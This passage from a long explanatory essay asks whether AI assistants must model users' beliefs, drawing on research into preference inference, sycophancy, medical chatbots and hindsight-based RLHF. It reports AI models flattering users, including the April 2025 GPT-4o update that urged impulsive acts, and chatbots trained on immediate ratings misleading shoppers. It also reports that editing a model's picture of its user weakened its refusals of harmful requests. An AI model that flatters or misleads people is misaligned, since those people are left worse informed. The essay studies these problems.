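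The method works even for some doctors who don't follow the best rule, such as one who ignores part of the patient's record. But it assumes that the observer and the doctor both know the true probabilities. Suppose the doctor is too pessimistic, and thinks that patients with a 0.2 chance of a heart attack have a 0.4 chance. If she starts to treat when she believes the chance is 0.4, she considers a missed heart attack 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer, who assumes that she sees the risks correctly, still infers 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Decisions made under uncertainty reveal preferences well if the observer already knows what the decision-maker believes, but the decisions alone don't reveal those beliefs.

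### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked how anyone could come to understand a complete stranger. In essays from the 1970s, Donald Davidson answered with the *principle of charity*, on which an interpreter has to assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent with one another, because otherwise nothing she says or does could be evidence of anything in particular. David Lewis's version, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), also covers desires. He proposed attributing to a person roughly the beliefs and desires she ought to have, given her evidence and upbringing.

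The principle of charity easily rules out interpretations in which the walker wants to get wet or someone would pay to be ill. People probably do something close to this in practice, and it is one way to supply the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong call for.

Assuming that people's beliefs are true wherever possible helps much less with ordinary mistakes. An assistant that did so would conclude that A believes 0.1 and would pay $500 to avoid the illness, and that the man with the ineffective drug wants the side effects. Lewis's version does better with A, because someone who has seen only advertisements for the supplement might reasonably believe 0.5. But the assistant then has to know what A has read and heard, which is much of what it was trying to find out.

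Charity also depends on the interpreter's idea of what is reasonable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that learned charitable interpretation from one group of people may misread another group.

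### When every explanation leads to the same advice

An assistant doesn't always need to know which explanation is true. If the supplement cost $5, it would be worth buying at the true chance of 0.1 whether avoiding the illness is worth $100 or $500, so the assistant could recommend it without knowing whether it was talking to A or B. Lang and Forré's covering belief models use a similar idea, since they have to get the values right but don't have to match the person's own concepts.

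When the explanations disagree, the assistant can still work out how much loss a wrong choice could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the data, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as correct. They propose finding the largest loss each action could cause under any reward function that fits, then choosing the action whose largest loss is smallest. The larger that loss is, the more the assistant needs further information.

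| Advice | Loss if the user is A | Loss if the user is B | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the supplement at $40 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Don't buy the supplement | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Have the injection at $200 | $110 | $0 | $110 |
| Don't have the injection | $0 | $250 | $250 |

The assistant should advise against the supplement, and that advice costs the user at most $10 a month. By the same rule it should recommend the injection, but that advice could cost the user $110 a month, which is a good reason to ask a question first. An assistant that worked this way would ask about users' beliefs only where the answer might change its advice enough to matter, so it would need far less than a complete picture of what each user thinks.

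The method assumes that its list of possible explanations includes the true one and excludes absurd ones. If the list includes the possibility that a user wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, any advice could be disastrous. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof that when every reward function remains possible, whatever an AI does might turn out at least half as badly as the worst thing it could have done.

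### Does leaving beliefs out avoid the problem?

Preferences are underdetermined too, even for a learner that knows exactly how the world works, so uncertainty about beliefs is not a reason for an AI to model only preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that no amount of data on an expert's behaviour can identify her reward function without further assumptions. Rewards can always move between earlier and later steps without changing what she does, as with the saver's 90 now and 100 next year.

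Economists deal with this by fixing one value in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of people reading serial fiction online, in which the researchers set the value of giving up the story at zero and measured everything else relative to it. The readers' beliefs about the next episode were central to their decisions, but according to the survey, it isn't clear how to estimate those beliefs.

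Leaving users' beliefs out of a model still involves choosing k(s), because it implicitly assigns everyone the probabilities that the designer or the AI considers correct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out something that affected people's decisions, the reward it learns can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints. This happened when the assistant assumed that A knew the true chance and inferred a value of $500.

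Leaving beliefs out has one advantage, which is that a model with fewer unknowns needs less data. If people are well informed, assuming so will also give better estimates than guessing at their errors from a handful of choices. Whether that assumption is safe depends on the subject. A commuter who drives the same roads every day probably knows how long they take, but someone who learned about a supplement from its advertisements may have little idea whether it works.

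## How well do language models represent and use what their users believe?

Suppose A tells a chatbot about the supplement. The chatbot may recognise that A thinks the supplement works half the time. It may then call the supplement a sensible purchase, because people like to hear that they are right. Or it may explain that the true chance is one in ten and address whatever made A more hopeful. Knowing a belief, agreeing with it and using it to help are different things. A chatbot can agree with A while knowing almost nothing about A, and it can give bad advice even when it knows exactly what A believes.

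Researchers have begun to measure how well language models represent what their users believe and how well they use that information. Companies replace their models every few months, so the newest ones may not have some of the weaknesses that researchers found.

### The picture of the user inside a model

Language models can answer the same question differently for different people, even when those people haven't described themselves. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these differences inside three fairly small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3). The "belief" in the title is the model's belief about its user, not the user's own.

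Their method uses two copies of the same model and changes neither:

1. One copy reads a real conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her income is low, middle or high. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. They take the list of numbers inside the network after it has read the conversation, *h*, and compress it from 4,096 numbers to 128: v = R × h
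3. The other copy sees only the question. The researchers add the compressed list to its own internal numbers, *g*: g′ = g + W × v
4. They adjust R and W, two grids of numbers, until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so whatever it picks up about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers.

If those numbers influence the model, changing them should change its answers. To test this, the researchers averaged the lists of numbers for users whom the model classed as, say, low-income, and did the same for middle-income users. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's internal numbers. In Llama, these edits changed the model's answer about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The effect was weaker in the other two models. The edits also changed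 37% of Llama's answers about attributes that the researchers weren't trying to alter.

Editing the model's representation of the user also changed how it responded. For example, it could recommend a different film. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of the same requests after the researchers had shifted its representation of the user from hostile to well-meaning. Editing the user's apparent gender made no more difference than a random edit.

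These models form a picture of the user that affects their behaviour, whether or not they mention it. But the picture that Holmov and colleagues extracted contains little about what the user believes. Its 13 attributes include the user's income, mood, trust in AI and whether they want the truth or only confirmation, but not their opinion on any particular subject. On average it shows a middle-income European man, but the researchers compared it only with the model's own answers and never with real users, so it may be wrong.

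They also found that describing a user to a model is a poor substitute for a real conversation. They trained a simple program to predict a user's attributes from the model's internal numbers after the user had opened with a revealing remark. It scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other remarks of the same kind, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Many personalisation experiments introduce the user with a short description, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

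Predicting how a person reasons is harder than guessing their income. Gulaya (2026) tried it in *Beyond Recall* with 14 public-domain autobiographies. Software condensed the first half of each book into a document of about 5,000 words on how its author tended to judge things, such as putting spiritual integrity above social consequences. A language model used the document to predict how the author would respond to situations from the second half. Five other language models then scored, from 1 to 5, how well the predictions matched what the author had written.

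Overall, the document improved predictions. It gave most of the benefit of supplying the entire first half of the book, at about a twenty-fifth of the length. It helped most with authors about whom the model had learned little in training, which is encouraging because the same is true of most of an assistant's users. The gains were largest on questions that called for interpretation, but the document sometimes made predictions worse on questions about plain facts.

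These results come from the developer of the software, and no human judged the predictions. An autobiography is also a much fuller record of a person than a few chats about vitamins. The document doesn't separate what people want from what they believe. An author who puts spiritual integrity above social consequences may value integrity for its own sake, or may expect to be punished in the next life for abandoning it. Either motive is enough to predict the next chapter, but an adviser who thought one of the author's beliefs was false would need to know which motive the author had.

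### Recognising a belief that is false

If a user writes "I believe that this supplement works half the time" and then asks, "Do I believe that this supplement works half the time?", the right answer is yes, whatever the true chance is. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues examined whether language models can distinguish beliefs from facts in this way in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and in 2025 published results for 24 models and 13,000 questions.

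Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They corrected the belief instead of confirming that the user held it. When the question was about what another person, such as "Mary", believes, a false belief lowered their accuracy by only 1.6%. So these models could represent a false belief, but often failed to do so when the user held it.

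A retest from August 2026 suggests why. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, each phrased in 18 ways. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on the false statements.

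The models seemed to be judging whether the statement was true instead of answering the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of the answers relied mainly on checking the facts. When the statement was false, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows the models' average accuracy on false statements.

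| How the user expresses the belief | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction removed much of the problem, so the models had mostly misread the question rather than lacked the ability to answer it. Results were less clear when Nguyen and Salim intervened inside the models, reducing their attention to the words of the statement as they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and only slightly reduced the model's ability to judge whether statements were true. The other models gained less or nothing.

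Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models, so their results don't show whether today's best assistants share this weakness. The question is also odd, since few users need a chatbot to tell them what they believe, and A may need a correction most of all.

The mistake would matter more in an assistant that keeps a record of its users' beliefs. If the assistant replaced A's 0.5 with the true figure of 0.1, it would overestimate how much A cares about avoiding the illness, and could recommend the injection that A shouldn't buy. Nature Asia gives the example of mental health care, where a doctor often has to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them.

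### When knowing the user leads to agreement

An assistant that has correctly recorded what a user believes may use that record to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Many chatbots now have a memory that condenses past conversations into a profile of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how such profiles affect sycophancy.

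In one study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice about personal conflicts, with and without context from these conversations, and the study measured how often they found no fault with the user. Adding a memory profile of the user raised this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, so a model can evidently have a profile of its user without becoming more agreeable.

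Some of the extra agreement did not depend on knowing anything about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation that contained no information about the person. The students also rated how closely the models' political explanations reflected their own views. Background from their conversations raised these ratings only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students fairly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Slanting an explanation towards someone's politics requires a model of their beliefs, so better belief models could make this kind of sycophancy worse.

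Information about a user can also make a model more willing to disagree. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on questions with and without a short description of an invented user, which gave details such as age, education and personality. Another language model compared the two answers, so a result of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

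When the user wanted personal advice, the answer written with the description was the more comforting one in 66% of pairs and the more hesitant one in 70%, but the more accepting of how the user saw the problem in only 27%. With the description, the models were gentler in tone and more likely to question the user's assumptions. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the description didn't affect how much the models blamed them.

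In debates, the description had the opposite effect. When the user disagreed with a position the model had just argued for, the answer written with the description was more open to the user's view in 73% of pairs. In longer, ten-round debates, which Kelley and Riedl ran with only one model, the description alone didn't make the model give way more often, but rebuttals that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. These rebuttals also made the model more likely to abandon a user's long-term goal in favour of what the user felt like doing at the time.

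Giving way to someone's experience isn't always a fault, because experience can be evidence, and the researchers had told the model that it could reconsider. Giving up the long-term goal is more worrying. If A wants to stay healthy but would rather not hear about side effects today, a good adviser should keep A's health in mind even after a few complaints. The users were all invented, and their descriptions covered what sort of people they were but not what they believed about the topic. The study shows that personal information can push a model either way, depending on the kind of conversation, but not what a model would do with an accurate record of a real user's beliefs.

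In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5, which argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, though the correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.29). But they changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much the conversation had changed their opinions.

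On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks that this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway.

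OpenAI reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. A model can learn from ratings that people like agreement, even if it has no record of what a particular person believes. Leaving out a model of users' beliefs therefore wouldn't prevent sycophancy.

How an assistant uses its record of A's belief depends on its aim. An assistant that aims to earn a thumbs-up can use the 0.5 to work out what A would like to hear, while one that aims to protect A's health at a reasonable price can use it to work out what to explain. An assistant can represent a belief without endorsing it, but training on A's approval gives it a reason to endorse it.

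### Why good medical knowledge didn't help patients

Medicine provides the best evidence on whether a model's knowledge reaches the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to decide what level of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

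People with a chatbot were no better than people without one at choosing the right care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The models themselves did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario.

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
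| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Missing information explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out something important in 16. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But the models also made mistakes that more information wouldn't obviously have prevented. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

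In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested the missing-information explanation on a much larger scale and with people's own symptoms. The Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked questions before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. Some participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't.

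The questions could be routine. Versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn in training were right 77.5% of the time, and versions that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits long experience in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors who had only read the referral letter and talked to the patient reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the tidy cases in most tests and what real patients say.

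However, the chatbots in both studies mainly lacked information about symptoms. The standard questions are about when a pain began, where it is and how bad it is, not what the patient thinks is causing it. An assistant could get all of this right without modelling the patient's beliefs. Beliefs matter when they affect what patients report. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that patients also describe sensations indirectly, run symptoms together and emphasise worries that turn out to be irrelevant. A woman convinced that her headaches come from stress may talk about her job and forget to mention her blurred vision.

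The second loss in Bean and colleagues' trial looks more like a problem of belief. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Several asked mainly narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A doctor who heard that question would learn what the patient suspected and could explain why the symptoms pointed to something else.

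But the transcripts don't show how often a prior belief was the obstacle. A long answer may have confused participants, or they may not have trusted the chatbot. They were also reading about an imaginary illness, so they had none of the fears or theories that people form about their own bodies. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

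Replacing the participants with language models wouldn't settle the matter. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and they found different scenarios hard. These differences are another reason to be cautious about Kelley and Riedl's invented users.

Breda and colleagues' study doesn't explain the second loss either, because it measured whether the chatbot's list was right, not what people concluded from it. A direct test would give real patients one of two assistants. Both would ask about symptoms, but only one would also ask what the patient thinks is wrong and shape its explanation around the answer. Researchers could then compare what the two groups believed afterwards and whether they sought the right care.

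## Can an AI serve someone well without modelling their beliefs?

An assistant for patients could ask what they think is wrong with them, but it could also deal with false beliefs in other ways. It could wait to see how things turn out before judging its advice to be good. It could give patients the facts, follow their instructions, or follow the standards of good practice for its job. None of these obviously requires a record of what anyone believes. If one of them works well enough, belief models are useful but not necessary.

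Some of these alternatives depend on beliefs less visibly. A designer who knows which mistakes people usually make can build a checklist around them, and a program that predicts what a user will do next has to account for what she believes. Of these two, only the prediction supports the claim that an AI must represent each individual's beliefs, because the checklist is the same for everybody.

### Judging advice by its results

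Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot tells her that a certain set has it. She gives the conversation a high rating, buys the set, and discovers at home that the chatbot was wrong. Her rating depended on her forecast of how the purchase would turn out, and the chatbot had influenced that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after she has found out. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

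Foresight value = Σₛ b(s) × EU(s)

Hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) × EU(s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the set having 8K or lacking it, and EU(s) is how well the shopper can expect to do in that state, given how she will now act. The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. The shopper's own probabilities, b, reflect what the chatbot told her, while P comes from a source that the chatbot's words can't affect.

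Real outcomes can take years to arrive, and it would be wrong to let people make bad purchases just to train a chatbot. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes:

1. The chatbot, which can see the details of three products, talks to a simulated customer who can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A *world model*, a program that predicts what happens next, reports whether the product meets her needs.
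4. An evaluator compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and the chatbot learns from the choice as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers used a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to simulate both the people and the world, and scored each purchase by its true utility. A product that lacks what the customer needs scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67.

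When the small model Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers' satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given after customers saw simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes. A poor simulator can work because, if the chatbot's words don't affect the simulated outcome, misleading the customer doesn't improve its rating.

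Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. The effect is large, but the setting suited the method because the researchers told participants what to look for and could reveal in a sentence whether a television had 8K. The supplement is a harder case, because someone who takes it and stays well can't tell whether they would have stayed well without it.

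Pensions are even harder because the results come so late. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks as the evaluator sees further ahead, but it may shrink slowly. If each year counts 95% as much as the one before, 95% of the total weight still lies ahead after one year, and 36% after 20 years.

If the shopper rates a real television after taking it home, nobody has to model what she believed in the shop. But if the outcome is simulated, the simulation has to model beliefs, because what a customer buys depends on what she believes after talking to the chatbot. If the simulated customer were too suspicious to fall for a lie about 8K, she would never buy the wrong set, and training would do little to discourage the lie. This is a model of customers in general, though, and after training the chatbot can serve a shopper honestly without keeping a record of her beliefs.

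### Telling evaluators what the AI can do

Imagine an evaluator who compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one clip the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so her choice depends on how well she thinks the car will drive after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* represents this by giving each clip a score:

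Score = Σₜ γᵗ × A(sₜ, aₜ)

The *advantage*, A, is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation, assuming the agent then behaves as the evaluator imagines. The evaluator is more likely to choose the clip with the higher score. In an earlier model of preferences, she imagines the agent behaving perfectly from then on.

The paper defines the ideal belief as whatever belief would lead her to choose so that training on those clips produces the best possible agent. If her estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the trained agent falls short by at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an error of 2 could mean a shortfall of up to 20. The proof covers single-step clips and evaluators who never choose a clip by mistake, and it assumes the agent obeys every preference.

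In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and made a random move some of the time. It usually did best when the simulated evaluator knew how often it moved at random. An agent that never did so earned 7.92 on average if the evaluator knew this, but 3.49 if the evaluator thought it moved at random 10% of the time. However, the most accurate belief about an AI isn't always the most useful one for training it. When the agent really did move at random 10% of the time, it earned 3.11 if the evaluator wrongly assumed that it never did, but 1.47 if the evaluator knew the truth.

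To test whether real evaluators behave like this, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, though, and neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also excluded every answer that a participant wasn't extremely confident about. Written comments from people who had seen the crash suggest that it lowered their opinion of the car, though it may also have put them in a cautious mood.

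The paper recommends telling evaluators about an agent's known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. This requires no model of any individual, since everyone can watch the same video. When it works, it is simpler than Lang and Forré's belief models, which are more useful for mistakes that nobody can correct before the rating. But developers have to predict before training what the agent will be able to do afterwards, and check that evaluators believe them.

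### Asking, or doing as told

The woman who asked for a cheaper pension thinks that pensions differ only in their fees. If an assistant asks whether she wants the cheapest fund of all or the cheapest one that invests like her present fund, she may well choose the first and end up with the cash fund, because she doesn't know that the investments matter. The assistant would do better to tell her that the cash fund would probably be worth $146,000 after 20 years and the similar fund $251,000, and ask which she prefers. She can answer that sensibly whatever she believed before, so the assistant doesn't have to find out what she believed.

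An assistant that states the likely result of every important step before taking it will expose many of the user's mistaken beliefs without looking for them. But these explanations can get long, so somebody has to decide what to mention. A woman who reads about all of a pension's exit charges, tax rules and risks, for example, may miss the one line that contradicts what she thought.

The same difficulty arises when an AI asks people about their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) points out that there are infinitely many comparisons an AI could ask someone to make. To find out whether she values integrity, it might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but to pick that question it must already have some idea of what integrity is. Similarly, to ask about her beliefs, an assistant needs some idea of which ones are likely to be wrong.

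In Breda and colleagues' trial, standard medical questions worked about as well as tailored ones. A pension provider could similarly use a checklist of what its customers most often misunderstand. The checklist would be a simple model of what the typical customer believes. It would probably catch a customer's assumption that all pensions grow at the same rate, but not her unusual idea that she pays a flat $50 a year.

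An assistant can't ask her about a mistake it hasn't noticed, and she won't raise it herself, because a false belief feels the same to her as a true one. But suppose she once mentioned paying "fifty a year". An assistant that compares her apparent beliefs with what it knows could spot the difference and ask about it. This works only if the assistant is better informed than she is. If its records wrongly put her fee at $50, even a perfect model of her beliefs would show no disagreement. Unnoticed mistakes are therefore a reason to model users' beliefs, but only in subjects where the AI knows more than they do.

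An assistant could also do as it is told and leave the consequences to the user. Many people would want this for small jobs that are easy to undo. But some instructions are impossible to carry out because they rest on a false belief. Suppose she says "pay this year's $50 pension fee from my current account" when the fee is actually $1,000. The assistant can refuse, pay the $1,000, or tell her about the difference. Even a strictly obedient assistant has to recognise her mistaken belief, although it needn't remember it afterwards.

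### What a fully informed person would want

A designer could instead aim the AI at what people would want if they knew the facts. Philosophers have developed this idea as the *full-information account* of well-being. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on this account, what is good for a person depends on what she would prefer if she had accurate information about the world and about what each option would be like. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. A man who would love pineapple may have no wish to eat it because he has never tried it. What these people would want with more information is a better guide to what is good for them than what they want now.

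John Harsanyi, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended versions of this account. Harsanyi separated the preferences people show from those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. His version gives more sensible answers in some cases. For example, a traveller who knew everything would not need a map, but she would want her actual self to carry one.

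Sobel had earlier called the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two very different lives, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument by the writer Gwern on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways she might do it. She could live the lives one after another, but someone who remembers several lives won't experience the next one as an ordinary person would. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end. She would then have several verdicts, each formed from inside a different life, and no obvious way to settle conflicts between them. Gwern replies that the objection defeats the approach only if the procedure must never make a mistake, which is too much to ask of any decision procedure.

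The philosopher Connie Rosati raised related objections in 1995. One, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, is that a person may have no reason to care what her informed self wants. Suppose she hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how they feel, so if she has none, the advice comes from someone with quite different concerns. Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, and still have enough personality left to prefer one. Norlin thinks she hasn't shown this to be impossible. He adds that both objections are aimed at an informed self who knows everything, and that a version limited to what the person is capable of knowing might avoid them.

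Rosati also argued that the account ties people to their current motives and so leaves out their ideals about what sort of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that these ideals can count among their motives.

Sometimes the facts don't settle what someone would want. In an example from *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a person who marries will develop standards too high for their marriage to meet. If they stay single, their standards will drop and marriage will look better. Whichever life they choose, they will prefer the other. Someone with more information could see this pattern but still not know which standards to use.

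These objections matter most for choices between whole ways of living. In the supplement case, full information is just one number, the true chance of 0.1, which A can understand without any change in personality.

Harsanyi's version defines what is good for a person without referring to her present beliefs. An AI may still need to know those beliefs to interpret her choices. For example, it needs A's probability of 0.5 to work out from A's purchases that avoiding the illness is worth $100 to A.

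In Railton's version, a person's present beliefs matter even to the definition, because the informed self is advising someone who still holds them. A fully informed A already knows everything about the supplement, but would want the actual A to hear why the chance is lower than 0.5, in an explanation that addresses whatever made A so hopeful. To give the same advice, an AI would have to know what the actual A believes.

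### What a good assistant would do

People judge a doctor or a librarian partly by the standards of the job, whatever a particular patient or reader prefers. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should likewise meet standards suited to their roles, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. They suggest that RLHF already works in much this way, since a rater judges how well a response follows an instruction and may not want such a response herself.

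Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what its user wants, or pretend that every hard choice has a best answer. It helps her make her own informed decision, gives her values priority over her passing requests, and won't help her harm others. Tan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when a user's wants change because she has learned something. But they point out that wants can also change through drift or deliberate effort, and then the later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones.

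This ideal doesn't refer directly to a model of the user's beliefs, but some jobs can't be done well without one. A good doctor finds out what patients believe about their illness, because someone who thinks diabetes is harmless until it hurts may never take their tablets. Tan and colleagues suggest that models of human decision-making could serve as the assistant's "theory-of-mind", but add that this may turn out to be unnecessary.

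Other jobs require much less belief modelling. A ticket machine can serve a passenger well without knowing why she thinks the train is the best way to travel. Role standards therefore limit the need for belief models to jobs that a good human worker couldn't do without finding out what people think. The paper argues for what the target should be but reports no trial of an assistant built this way, so it doesn't show how much belief modelling each role would need in practice.

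### Wants that form during the conversation

The alternatives so far mostly assume that users have formed their preferences before they interact with an AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences during the interaction. They cite research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. People's preferences can also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. If Kanwal and Tran are right, an AI that asks a clarifying question to discover a user's preference may help create that preference.

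Their mathematical sketch gives beliefs a place of their own:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants, *b* is what she believes, *a* is the AI's action, and *m* is how the AI presents information and asks questions. In the formula, the values of *x*, θ and *b* at the next step depend on all five.

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI improve someone's life only within certain limits. One limits how far and how fast it may shift her preferences, compared with a baseline such as leaving her alone or, in education, giving her a human tutor. Another, which they call *epistemic integrity*, concerns factual beliefs that influence what she wants:

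E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

On average, the AI must not make these beliefs less accurate. Suppose a shop's assistant tells A that thousands of customers reorder the supplement, and A's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The true chance is 0.1, so A's error has grown from 0.4 to 0.5, even though everything the assistant said was true. An assistant that checks only its own statements would miss this. To respect the limit, it would have to estimate what A believes before and after hearing them.

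This approach starts by criticising the idea of matching people's preferences, and it explicitly requires an AI to model their beliefs. Telling beliefs and preferences apart is still difficult, since an AI can observe neither *b* nor θ directly. Kanwal and Tran present the approach as a starting point, without experiments, and leave open how to measure someone's errors. They also say that simpler models may be enough for a system whose influence is small and brief.

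### When a belief model adds nothing

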